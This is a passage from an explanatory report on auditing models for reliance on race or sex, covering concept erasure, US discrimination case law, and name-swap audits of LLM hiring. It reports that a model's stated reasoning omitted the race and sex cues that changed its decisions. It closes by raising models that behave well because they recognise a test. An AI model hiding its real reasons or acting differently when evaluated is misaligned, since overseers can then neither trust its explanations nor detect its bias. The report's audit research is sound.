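Withholding a feature leaves its proxies in place, and retraining can create new ones. Datta and colleagues withheld marital status from a decision tree trained on about 48,000 census records to predict who had a high income. The tree relied on relationship status, which is essentially a more detailed version of marital status. After they removed relationship status too and retrained, the new tree contained a weaker proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses. Removing those three features could have made the model less accurate, so they repaired the tree instead, leaving most of it unchanged.

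### Erasing a concept from activations

*Concept erasure* edits a network's activations so that a certain class of predictors can no longer recover a concept, such as sex, from them. Elazar and colleagues used it to test whether a model relies on a concept. In their test, called *amnesic probing*, a researcher erases the concept and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. They erased the concept by repeatedly training a linear classifier to detect it and removing the directions the classifier used.

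Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, repeated the test on BERT, an early language model, with parts of speech as the concept. The older method removed 360 dimensions from the activations, yet a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. This removal changed the model's predictions most at layer 6. The new method, LEACE, removed only 17 dimensions and changed predictions most at layer 11. Some of the older method's effect may therefore have come from removing information other than part of speech.

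LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that gives each group the same average activations:

E[x | man] = E[x | woman].

Belrose and colleagues prove that average activations are equal for both sexes exactly when no linear predictor of sex can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error. A linear predictor computes a weighted sum of the activations, so if the average activations are equal, its average output is also the same for both sexes.

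The guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose one activation is 0 for every woman, 1 for half of the men and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear predictor learns nothing about sex from it. But its absolute value is 0 for every woman and 1 for every man, and a network can compute that with two neurons. Belrose and colleagues say that guarding a concept against a class of predictors prevents a model from using it only if that class is expressive enough relative to the model.

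They also tried *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in turn. Scrubbing parts of speech from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect. Another linear eraser raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher who used only that one would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

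### Can erasure stop nonlinear predictors?

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) developed a method that removes nonlinear dependence gradually, so they could measure how much useful information is lost along the way. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better.

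*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that earlier nonlinear methods give only limited guarantees of complete erasure. It derives a guarantee that holds if the edited representation is independent of the concept and a decoder can reconstruct the original from the edited representation and the concept together. An auditor would still need to establish that a trained eraser meets both conditions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) offers an eraser that guarantees perfect erasure but assumes that the activations take finitely many values with a known distribution, which may be hard to estimate from little data.

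Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor of a concept without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Even complete erasure has a limitation when the concept correlates with what the model is supposed to predict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and the argument can be restated for the lender. Suppose men repay loans more often than women, and a score predicts repayment. If the score revealed nothing about sex beyond what repayment reveals, men would have a higher average score, because more of them repay. Erasure makes the two averages equal. Men and women with the same repayment outcome must therefore get different average scores for at least one of the two outcomes, so the score still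 carries information about sex.

He and colleagues found this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the erased activations did worse at identifying patients with tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still gave information about the tube, so an auditor could easily have mistaken the attacker's poor result for a pass. He and colleagues point out that a linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE performs at chance by construction, so that result is not evidence of anything.

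Belrose and colleagues saw a related effect when they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They used a classifier to predict each person's profession and measured how much its success rate differed between women and men in the same profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations.

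### The altered model and the original

The guarantee from an eraser concerns the altered model, and it can hold even if erasure makes that model depend on sex when the original did not. Suppose half the applicants are men, 70% of men and 30% of women have high incomes, and a layer of the network contains both A and Q. The original model's score is simply Q. If we apply LEACE to this layer to erase sex, the value in the income position becomes

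Q − 0.4 · (A − 0.5).

This lowers every man's score by 0.2 and raises every woman's by 0.2, so both groups now average 0.5. No linear predictor can recover sex from the layer. But flipping an applicant's sex now changes the score by 0.4, though it had no effect on the original model's score.

Amnesic probing is used to infer what the original model relied on, but erasure can mislead in both directions. If sex and income always agree, erasing one erases the other. A model that uses only income then gives everyone the same score, and an auditor might conclude that it had relied on sex. If erasure changes nothing, the original model may still have used a nonlinear trace of sex that LEACE left in place, or a backup mechanism may have taken over after the edit.

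A lender that wants the eraser's guarantee has to deploy the altered model. With LEACE, the guarantee covers only linear predictors and strictly holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new applicants, the group averages may differ slightly, so a linear predictor may again do better than chance.

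## What does discrimination law count as using a protected attribute?

American discrimination law has no single definition of using a protected attribute. Some statutes require proof that the decision depended on the attribute. Another rule requires only that the attribute contributed to the decision, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The law also allows some claims based on a policy's unequal effects, whether or not the policy used the attribute.

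### But-for causation in *Bostock*

The main federal law against discrimination at work is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (EEOC, 1964) forbids employers from refusing to hire someone, firing them or otherwise discriminating against them "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".

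In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the Supreme Court majority that "because of" incorporates the but-for test, in which we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A decision can have several but-for causes, so sex need not be the only reason or the main one. If two cars crash because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, each mistake is a but-for cause of the crash. Likewise, an employer who fires women for supporting the Yankees, but tolerates men who do, fires the women because of their sex.

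The employers in *Bostock* disputed what else should change when a court imagines an employee as the opposite sex. Clayton County had allegedly fired Gerald Bostock for being gay. The employers wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. The Supreme Court instead compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the county would have kept, and concluded that his sex was a but-for cause. Under the employers' approach, an employer who hired only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries could defend rejecting a woman who applied to be a mechanic by pointing out that he would also reject a man who applied to be a secretary.

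A policy of firing gay employees has the same form as the "exclusive or" example. Let A = 1 for a man and Q = 1 for someone attracted to men. The employer keeps an employee if exactly one of these is 1. Bostock is at (1,1). The employers compared him with a woman attracted to women, at (0,0), which is the baseline that gave sex a Shapley value of zero. The Court compared him with a woman attracted to men, at (0,1), which is the comparison occlusion makes. An auditor who relied on that Shapley value would have cleared a policy that the Court held unlawful.

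The employers also pointed out that a company could ask applicants to tick a box if they are gay, and reject those who do, without learning anyone's sex. Gorsuch replied with the example of a form that has one box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it violates Title VII, even without knowing any applicant's race or religion. Withholding the protected attribute from a model is therefore not always a defence, although the box in this example is defined by race and religion, not merely correlated with them.

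The box example also shows a weakness of changing one thing at a time, which the opinion does not discuss. A black Catholic would still tick the box if only his race or only his religion were different, so neither one by itself is a but-for cause of his rejection.

### The motivating-factor rule

Three decades earlier, the Court had rejected the but-for reading of the same words. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. Partners had complained about how she treated staff, and the trial judge found these complaints genuine. But some partners had also judged her by stereotypes about women. The partner who explained the decision advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up.

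Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), argued that courts should examine the employer's reasons at the moment of decision. Under a but-for test, they would instead consider a hypothetical situation in which one of those reasons was absent. His example has the same structure as the parallel program: two forces push an object, and either alone would have moved it. On a strict but-for test, neither force caused the movement, so an overdetermined event might have no cause, a conclusion Brennan rejected with the words "This cannot be so".

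In Brennan's view, sex plays a motivating part in a decision if the employer would have named it in a truthful answer when asked for its reasons at that moment. The employer could still escape liability through the *same-decision defence*, by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering sex. Brennan saw no contradiction in saying both that sex was a factor and that the result would have been the same without it.

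He also limited the defence to legitimate reasons that motivated the decision at the time. The employer had to show that such a reason would have been enough by itself.

Congress changed the rule in 1991. Section 703(m) of Title VII now makes an employment practice unlawful if a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated it. An employer can no longer defeat the claim by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, but that proof limits the remedies. A court may then declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop and make it pay some legal costs, but may not award damages or order it to hire, reinstate or promote the person. Plaintiffs can still use the older but-for test, which Bostock's case relied on.

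### Statutes that require but-for causation

Congress did not make the same change to the law on age discrimination. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc.* (2009), Jack Gross sued his employer after it reassigned him at the age of 54 and gave many of his duties to a woman in her early forties. The judge told the jury to find for Gross if age had "played a part or a role", unless the employer proved that it would have demoted him anyway, and Gross won. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this instruction was wrong. It held that a worker who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause, and that the burden of proof never shifts to the employer.

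In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020, reproduced by FindLaw), the Court reached a similar conclusion about section 1981, an 1866 law that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. A Black-owned television company had sued Comcast for refusing to carry its channels. A lower court had let the case proceed because race might have played "some role" in the refusal. Gorsuch wrote that, under the statute's wording, the question is instead what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white.

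Even within Title VII, the causation standard depends on the claim. Under the Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Nassar*, an employee who claims retaliation for complaining about discrimination must prove but-for causation, while one who claims discrimination itself can use the motivating-factor rule.

The *Comcast* decision left open whether section 1981 guarantees an equal process as well as an equal outcome. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that it does, using the example of a lender that asks white borrowers for one reference letter and black borrowers for five. If a black borrower supplies all five and gets the loan, race made no difference to the lender's final decision, but it was a but-for cause of the demand for four extra letters. If Ginsburg is right, an auditor needs to test whether a system treats applicants differently at intermediate steps, even under a but-for rule.

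It is also unclear whether but-for statutes make an exception for overdetermination. In *Burrage v. United States*, a case about a death after the use of several drugs, Justice Antonin Scalia (2014) noted that courts have sometimes made one. If two people independently inflict fatal wounds at the same moment, a court will generally hold each liable for the death. Scalia did not need to accept or reject this exception, because no expert could say that the defendant's heroin would have been fatal alone. But he refused to count every contribution as a cause, arguing that nobody would say a baseball team's 5–2 victory resulted from a home run in the first inning.

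### One rejection under each rule

Suppose an employer rejects anyone who fails a test, and also rejects all women. A woman applies and fails the test. Both reasons motivate her rejection, and either would have been enough. An auditor changes her sex to male on the application, keeps everything else the same and finds that the employer's model still rejects her.

The table gives the results if courts apply no exception for overdetermination. It replaces her sex with her age for age discrimination, and with her race for section 1981.

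| Rule | Result | What the unchanged rejection establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, but-for route | She loses | Sex was not a but-for cause |
| *Price Waterhouse*, before 1991 | She loses if the employer proves its defence | The decision would have been the same |
| Title VII, motivating-factor route | She wins, with limited remedies | Only that the remedies are limited |
| Age discrimination | She loses | Age was not a but-for cause |
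| Section 1981 | She loses, at least on the final decision | Race was not a but-for cause of that decision |

The auditor's null result therefore settles the but-for question about this decision, as long as the employer used the tested model and no other input reveals her sex. It does not show that the employer acted lawfully under the motivating-factor rule. If courts adopted the exception for overdetermination, the result would not settle the but-for claims either.

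Ablating an internal component is weaker evidence, because the legal test is what would have happened to a person of a different sex, and a backup component may still encode the applicant's actual sex.

The ordered programs show what the motivating-factor rule adds. Let A = 1 now mean that the applicant is a woman, Q = 1 that she failed the test, and Y = 1 that the employer rejects her. In the forbidden-first program, the employer rejects her for her sex and would have used the test result only if she had been a man. In the permitted-first program, it rejects her for failing the test, without considering her sex. Flipping her sex changes neither decision. But if asked for its reason, a truthful employer would name her sex if it had followed the forbidden-first program and the test if it had followed the permitted-first program. A court applying the motivating-factor rule to software like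 this would therefore need evidence about how the program reached its decision.

The two versions of the same-decision defence also give different results in the forbidden-first case. The test result did not motivate the rejection, so the employer could not have used it as a defence under Brennan's opinion. The 1991 text refers only to what the employer would have done without the forbidden factor. Read literally, it would let this employer avoid damages, because the test would have led to the same rejection.

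In the cancelling program, the religious candidate would lose a but-for claim because the firm would have rejected him even if he had not been religious. But if Billy answered truthfully, he would give religion as his reason, which supports a motivating-factor claim. Beckers reached a similar conclusion from his theory of causation.

A certificate of non-use would have to establish much more than a court usually needs to decide. In a civil case, the party with the burden of proof normally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, and an individual's claim concerns a particular decision. An employer could therefore win with evidence far too weak to certify its model for every applicant.

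### Claims about unequal effects

The rules so far concern *disparate treatment*, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Title VII also prohibits some practices that have a *disparate impact*. For example, a rejected applicant can challenge a practice that disproportionately excludes women, even if nobody considered anyone's sex. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer shows this, the applicant can win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

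Even perfect proof that a model did not use a protected attribute would not rebut a disparate-impact claim. If a hiring model reads only a test score, flipping an applicant's sex never changes its output, but the test may still exclude far more women than men. Applicants normally have to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but section 703(k) of Title VII lets them challenge a decision-making process as a whole if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could matter for a neural network in which no single component produces the disparity.

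Trying to remove a disparity can itself be illegal. Section 703(l) prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, based on a protected characteristic. An employer who equalised men's and women's average test scores, as LEACE did with the lender's scores, would violate section 703(l).

US federal agencies have moved away from enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to make this enforcement a lower priority, and later that year the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The CFPB's disputed revisions to Regulation B are part of the same shift. But an executive order can't repeal section 703(k) of Title VII, and applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims under that law.

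### Explaining a decision in the European Union

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, which is separate from the ban on discrimination. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that the explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the system had used and how.

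The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

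The suggested explanation describes dependence, which may not explain how the system used her data. If the credit assessor ran the forbidden-first program, it could truthfully tell a man with a high income that changing his sex would have made no difference, without telling him that the program had approved him because he was a man.

### Decisions without a motive

None of these American cases involved a model that had learned its rules from data, and it is unsettled how the law's references to intention and motive apply to one. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in the Supreme Court's age discrimination case, argued that but-for causation is relatively easy to apply to physical events but much harder to apply to motives. We can't rerun an employer's decision with different thoughts in his head. An auditor can rerun a model with a different sex on the form, but Brennan's question about truthful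 reasons has no obvious equivalent for a model. A language model can generate an answer, but that answer may not describe the computation that produced the decision.

Courts could instead look at the intentions of the people who built or deployed the model. In an earlier case discussed in *Bostock*, an employer charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. Its statistics were accurate and it had no hostility towards women, but it still intentionally treated them differently because of their sex. An employer that gives a model the sex field because this improves the model's predictions is in a similar position.

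Discrimination is harder to call intentional when a model infers sex from other inputs without anyone knowing. One could argue that the employer intends to apply whatever rule the model has learned, just as the employer with the "black or Catholic" box need not know which description fits a particular applicant. But that employer knew that its rule depended on race and religion, while an employer that has never tested its model may not know that the model relies on sex. If an audit reveals the dependence and the employer keeps using the model, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

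## What can an audit for reliance on race or sex establish?

An audit of a language model can set an upper limit on how often race or sex changes the model's decisions for the kinds of cases and prompts tested, but it usually can't show that they played no part. Auditors either swap the name or stated attribute in otherwise identical applications, or remove the model components that represent race or sex.

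### Swapping names

Name-swap audits use a method from labour economics, in which researchers send employers identical résumés under names that suggest different races. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers for about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

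The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. In a similar test of sex with 48,048 pairs per model, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men and ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The race gap reversed and then disappeared across OpenAI's successive models, so an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

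These gaps are averages. To get the race gap, we take the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the White name, subtract the number in which it accepted only the Black name, and divide by the total number of pairs.

| Model | Accepted only the White name | Accepted only the Black name | Share of pairs with different decisions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
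| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 |

GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap, yet swapping the name changed more of its decisions than it did for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 changes went in both directions and almost cancelled, much as positive and negative steps do in a Shapley value. A gap near zero therefore supports the claim that the model accepts both groups of names about equally often, but not that its individual decisions don't depend on the name.

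*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a two-stage system. Each synthetic résumé was given eight names that suggested different combinations of race and sex, and four language models wrote 982,656 summaries of the résumés. The last sentence of each summary assessed how well the applicant suited the job, and a second model then scored the applicant from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored applicants from that sentence alone, no group of names did significantly better than another. But the eight scores for the same résumé and job differed in 57% of cases, and by two points or more in 14%, which an audit that compared only group averages would have missed.

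### Is it the name or the wording?

Swapping a person's race or sex also changes the text, so a changed decision doesn't prove that the model responded to that attribute. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

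One proposal is to compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, and test whether the swap moves the model's probabilities more. The edits should be similar in size because larger edits have larger effects. On one medical question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%.

With this baseline, many apparent effects disappeared. Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of medical advice and found significant effects in only 5 of 120 tests. All five came from adding exclamations and other colourful language, and none from changing or removing the patient's sex. In a benchmark of decisions such as loans and hiring, none of 14 demographic comparisons was significant, although some of the raw effects were large. The method can detect strong effects. For example, when the question was whether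 the patient was male, swapping the sex changed 87% of one model's answers.

Running the same prompt several times is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it. In the medical advice study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the model's random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered audit in which Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the name in hiring, lending and medical cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between ratings and rankings changed the results almost as much as changing the demographic group did. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) adds that ties and a preference for one position in the list were among the causes of the difference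 between ratings and rankings.

A paraphrase baseline protects a developer from a false accusation, but it doesn't help to certify non-use. If swapping the patient's sex reliably changes a diagnosis, that diagnosis depended on how the question stated the patient's sex, even if a paraphrase would have changed it too. A model can be no more sensitive to sex than to wording and still change one answer in seven when the sex changes. Yang and colleagues caution that a null result means only that the effect is indistinguishable from the baseline. Their medical advice data covered just 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the baseline, so the test could miss a real effect.

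### Adding realistic context

An audit that finds no bias with a simple prompt can also find it with a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a short, generic job description, the gaps in interview rates between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

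Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the details for Meta, the gap between Black and White candidates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all these tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

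The models' stated reasoning did not reveal their reliance on race or sex. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, without mentioning either in its reasoning. In one example, it accepted a Black woman, citing the transferable skills from her military career. It rejected a White man with the same résumé, and its reasons included his lack of experience at a modern technology company. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method flags a factor if changing it significantly affects the decisions but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it.

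The models also responded to less direct cues. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Several models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A name swap leaves such cues in place, so a null result doesn't rule out that a model relies on them.

The simple prompts probably showed so little bias partly because the models accepted almost everyone. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates without realistic context, and 40% to 83% with it. At an average acceptance rate of 95%, the gap between two equally large groups can't exceed 10 percentage points, even if every rejected candidate belongs to the same group. Mistral Small 24B had both the largest fall in acceptance, from 87% to 40%, and the largest increase in bias.

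### 2,000 pairs with no changed decision

Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 applications at random from an employer's files, swaps the applicant's name and stated sex in each, and finds that none of the model's decisions change. Suppose also that the model always gives the same answer to the same application.

So none of these 2,000 decisions depended on the swapped details. Using the earlier sampling bound of about 3/n, the auditor can also be 95% confident that the swap would change fewer than about 0.15% of decisions on applications from the same source. Both conclusions hold only for the prompt and the kinds of names the auditor used.

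An employer can pass this audit even if sex contributed to some of its decisions. If all 2,000 applicants are qualified and the employer runs the forbidden-first program, with qualifications in place of income, it would pass even though it interviewed every man because he was a man.

Clear-cut cases also make the sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose qualifications alone settle 90% of applications, some as acceptances and some as rejections. Then 1,800 of the 2,000 pairs would have come out the same even if the model favored men in every borderline case. Only the other 200 pairs test for a preference. Since none of them changed, the auditor can rule out that sex decides more than about 1.5% of borderline cases, but this bound is ten times weaker than the one calculated from all 2,000 pairs.

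| Pairs tested, with no changes | Bound for borderline cases | Bound for all applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drawn at random (200 of them borderline) | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 2,000 borderline | 0.15% | 0.015% |

The second row assumes that the swap can't change the clear-cut cases. If that is true, testing only borderline cases makes both bounds ten times tighter for the same amount of work.

Borderline cases are more informative because a small change in the score can change the decision. Suppose a female name lowers the log-odds of an interview by 0.5, and the model accepts anyone whose probability is above 50%. For a strong candidate, the probability falls from 95% to 92%, and the decision stays the same. For a borderline candidate, it falls from 55% to 43%, and the model rejects her instead of accepting her.

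Yang and colleagues found an effect of about this size when they asked a language model, Qwen3-32B, whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Rewriting a biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Because the model was very confident about most biographies, the rewrite changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. An auditor with access to the probabilities can detect such an effect even if no decision changes.

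Swapping an unqualified applicant's sex would also show that the forbidden-first program depends on sex. But it wouldn't show whether sex helped a qualified man, because the permitted-first program gives the same results.

### Finding the borderline cases

The test cases need to be close to the *model's* cutoff, which may not be where a human recruiter would put it. An auditor who can see the model's scores can select applications near the cutoff. Without scores, the auditor can weaken or strengthen a résumé step by step until the decision changes, and make the swap there. If the model requires two more years of experience from women than from men, this method will reveal the difference even if few real applicants fall between the two thresholds.

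Nghiem and colleagues suggest an even simpler check, running the same application twice with different random seeds. When swapping the name caused an unusually large change in the tone of an assessment, changing only the seed also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. Large changes were generally less common when the résumé matched the job well. Repeated runs can therefore help find fragile cases without any information about race or sex. They would miss the remaining 12% to 28%, where the tone changed greatly with the name but not with the seed.

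Auditors should still test a random sample of applications. For example, a model could apply a special rule to women with excellent qualifications, and a sample of borderline cases would never include them. Auditors also need the random sample to estimate how many real applications are borderline.

### Removing race and sex inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations. For race, they averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about White people. They used the difference, after rescaling it, as a direction u of length 1. Wherever an activation v occurs, the edit replaces it with

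v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. After this edit, v′ · u equals b for every applicant, so that direction no longer distinguishes them. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex, at every layer and every word.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. It also reduced the gaps between candidates from different colleges, even though its directions came from separate texts unconnected to those colleges. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges, since prestige or location would be less likely to lie along the same directions.

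Removing the race direction changed the original models' decisions, so that direction had contributed to them, which is evidence that the models used race. If the edit had changed nothing, the original models might still have used race through a backup mechanism or another direction. The small gaps in the edited models are evidence of near-equal treatment on average, but as in a name-swap audit, individual decisions could still change in opposite ways and cancel out in the average.

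The edit can also change how many candidates a model accepts. With realistic context, it raised the share that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that can't explain all of this 13.5-point increase. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would increase the average by only 6 points. An employer that adopted the edited model would be screening candidates noticeably more leniently.

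Karvonen and Marks also explored whether attribution scores could predict which apparently fair models would become biased in realistic settings. Models seemed to show more bias in those settings when their components related to race or sex had larger scores. They drew no firm conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to analyse the data.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a method for removing a classifier's reliance on sex when sex perfectly predicts the correct answer in the training data. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

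Their method, SHIFT, uses *sparse autoencoders*, separately trained networks that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a direction represents by reading the texts that activate it. Marks and colleagues first identified the directions that most affected each classifier's accuracy. They found 67 in a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M and 46 in one built on Gemma-2-2B. They judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to a person's profession, for example because the directions promoted words associated with women. They ablated those directions together, then retrained the classifier's last layer on the original one-sided data.

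| Share of predictions matching the person's... | Pythia: profession | Pythia: sex | Gemma: profession | Gemma: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

A classifier whose predictions were unrelated to sex would score 50% in the columns for sex. The original classifiers were better at detecting sex than profession, and ablation removed almost all of their ability to detect sex. Ablating the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

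SHIFT could have missed a dormant backup when it selected directions. If it had missed a strong one, the match with sex would have stayed high after the joint ablation, but it fell. Retraining could also have restored the reliance on sex, because sex still predicted profession perfectly in the training data. The match was low after both steps, which is much better evidence against reliance on sex than an unchanged output after a single ablation would be.

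These results still don't certify that the edited classifier ignores sex. A score of 50% is an average, so a classifier that favoured men in half the biographies and women in the other half would also get 50%. An auditor could check for this by swapping the sex in each biography and running the edited classifier again. The method also depends on people's judgement of what each direction represents, and the autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained.

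### Training for invariance

Developers can also train a model to treat matched prompts alike. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. They trained a small language model to produce answers rated highly by a *reward model*, a separate network that scores answers. The answers became more helpful but also differed more by race and sex, partly because the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a White or male person.

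Their most successful remedy compares answers under the same prompt. Given two matching prompts, one about a woman and one about a man, it takes the answers written for the man, changes the gendered words, and scores them as answers to the woman's prompt. Training then penalises any difference between the average score of these answers and the average score of the answers written for her. The same procedure is applied to the woman's answers under the man's prompt.

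This reduced the growth of bias but did not prevent it. Even a penalty of zero would show only that the average scores were equal on the training pairs, and two sets of answers with different advice can have the same average score.

Another of their methods trained the model to give each next word the same probability under both prompts. It did well on benchmarks with yes/no or multiple-choice answers but much worse on free-form answers, where the model inserted comments about the person's race or sex. Demir and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are not enough to certify invariance. Such a test may be adequate for an employer that uses only a yes/no answer, but not for one whose recruiters read the model's written assessment.

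### A statistical guarantee for each word

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, offer a formal guarantee that applies while a model is generating text. Their method runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which neutral placeholders replace sensitive words. It then blends the two sets of logits:

blended logits = (1 − λ) · original + λ · masked.

The method allows only words that are probable enough under both the blended and the masked version. It sets the cutoff using a separate collection of texts in which the correct next word is known. The method guarantees that, at any given step, the allowed words include the correct next word with probability at least 1 − α. Fayyazi and colleagues mostly use α = 0.10, which makes that probability at least 90%.

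This guarantee is an average over contexts that resemble the calibration texts, so it may not hold for a particular applicant. It also applies to only one word at a time. Adding up a 10% risk for each word of a 256-word answer gives a limit far above 100%, so the whole answer has no guarantee. If no word qualifies, the method uses the most probable word under the blend, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

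The guarantee concerns which words remain available, so it can hold while sex still affects the decision. Suppose the original prompt gives "yes" log-odds of +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and the masked prompt gives 0. With λ = 0.6, close to the value Fayyazi and colleagues chose in one test, the blended log-odds are +0.4 and −0.4. The man gets a "yes" 60% of the time and the woman 40%, compared with 73% and 27% without the method. If the cutoff is below 40%, both "yes" and "no" remain available for both applicants, so the guarantee is met.

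Standard measures of bias fell by 30% to 55% across six models and several benchmarks, but the bias did not disappear. On a hiring dataset, the gap between groups fell from 0.184 to 0.118 for LLaMA-2-13B.

Setting λ to 1 would give a stronger result, because the model would then answer from the masked prompt alone. The masked words could affect the decision only through their length, since the method inserts more placeholders for a longer name. But the rest of the résumé could still reveal the applicant's race or sex, and Fayyazi and colleagues say their method does not detect every implicit bias.

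## What can an audit for reliance on evaluation cues establish?

An audit can show that a model still behaves well on the tested tasks when it is less likely to recognise a test, but it usually can't rule out that recognising the test contributed to the good behaviour the auditor originally saw.

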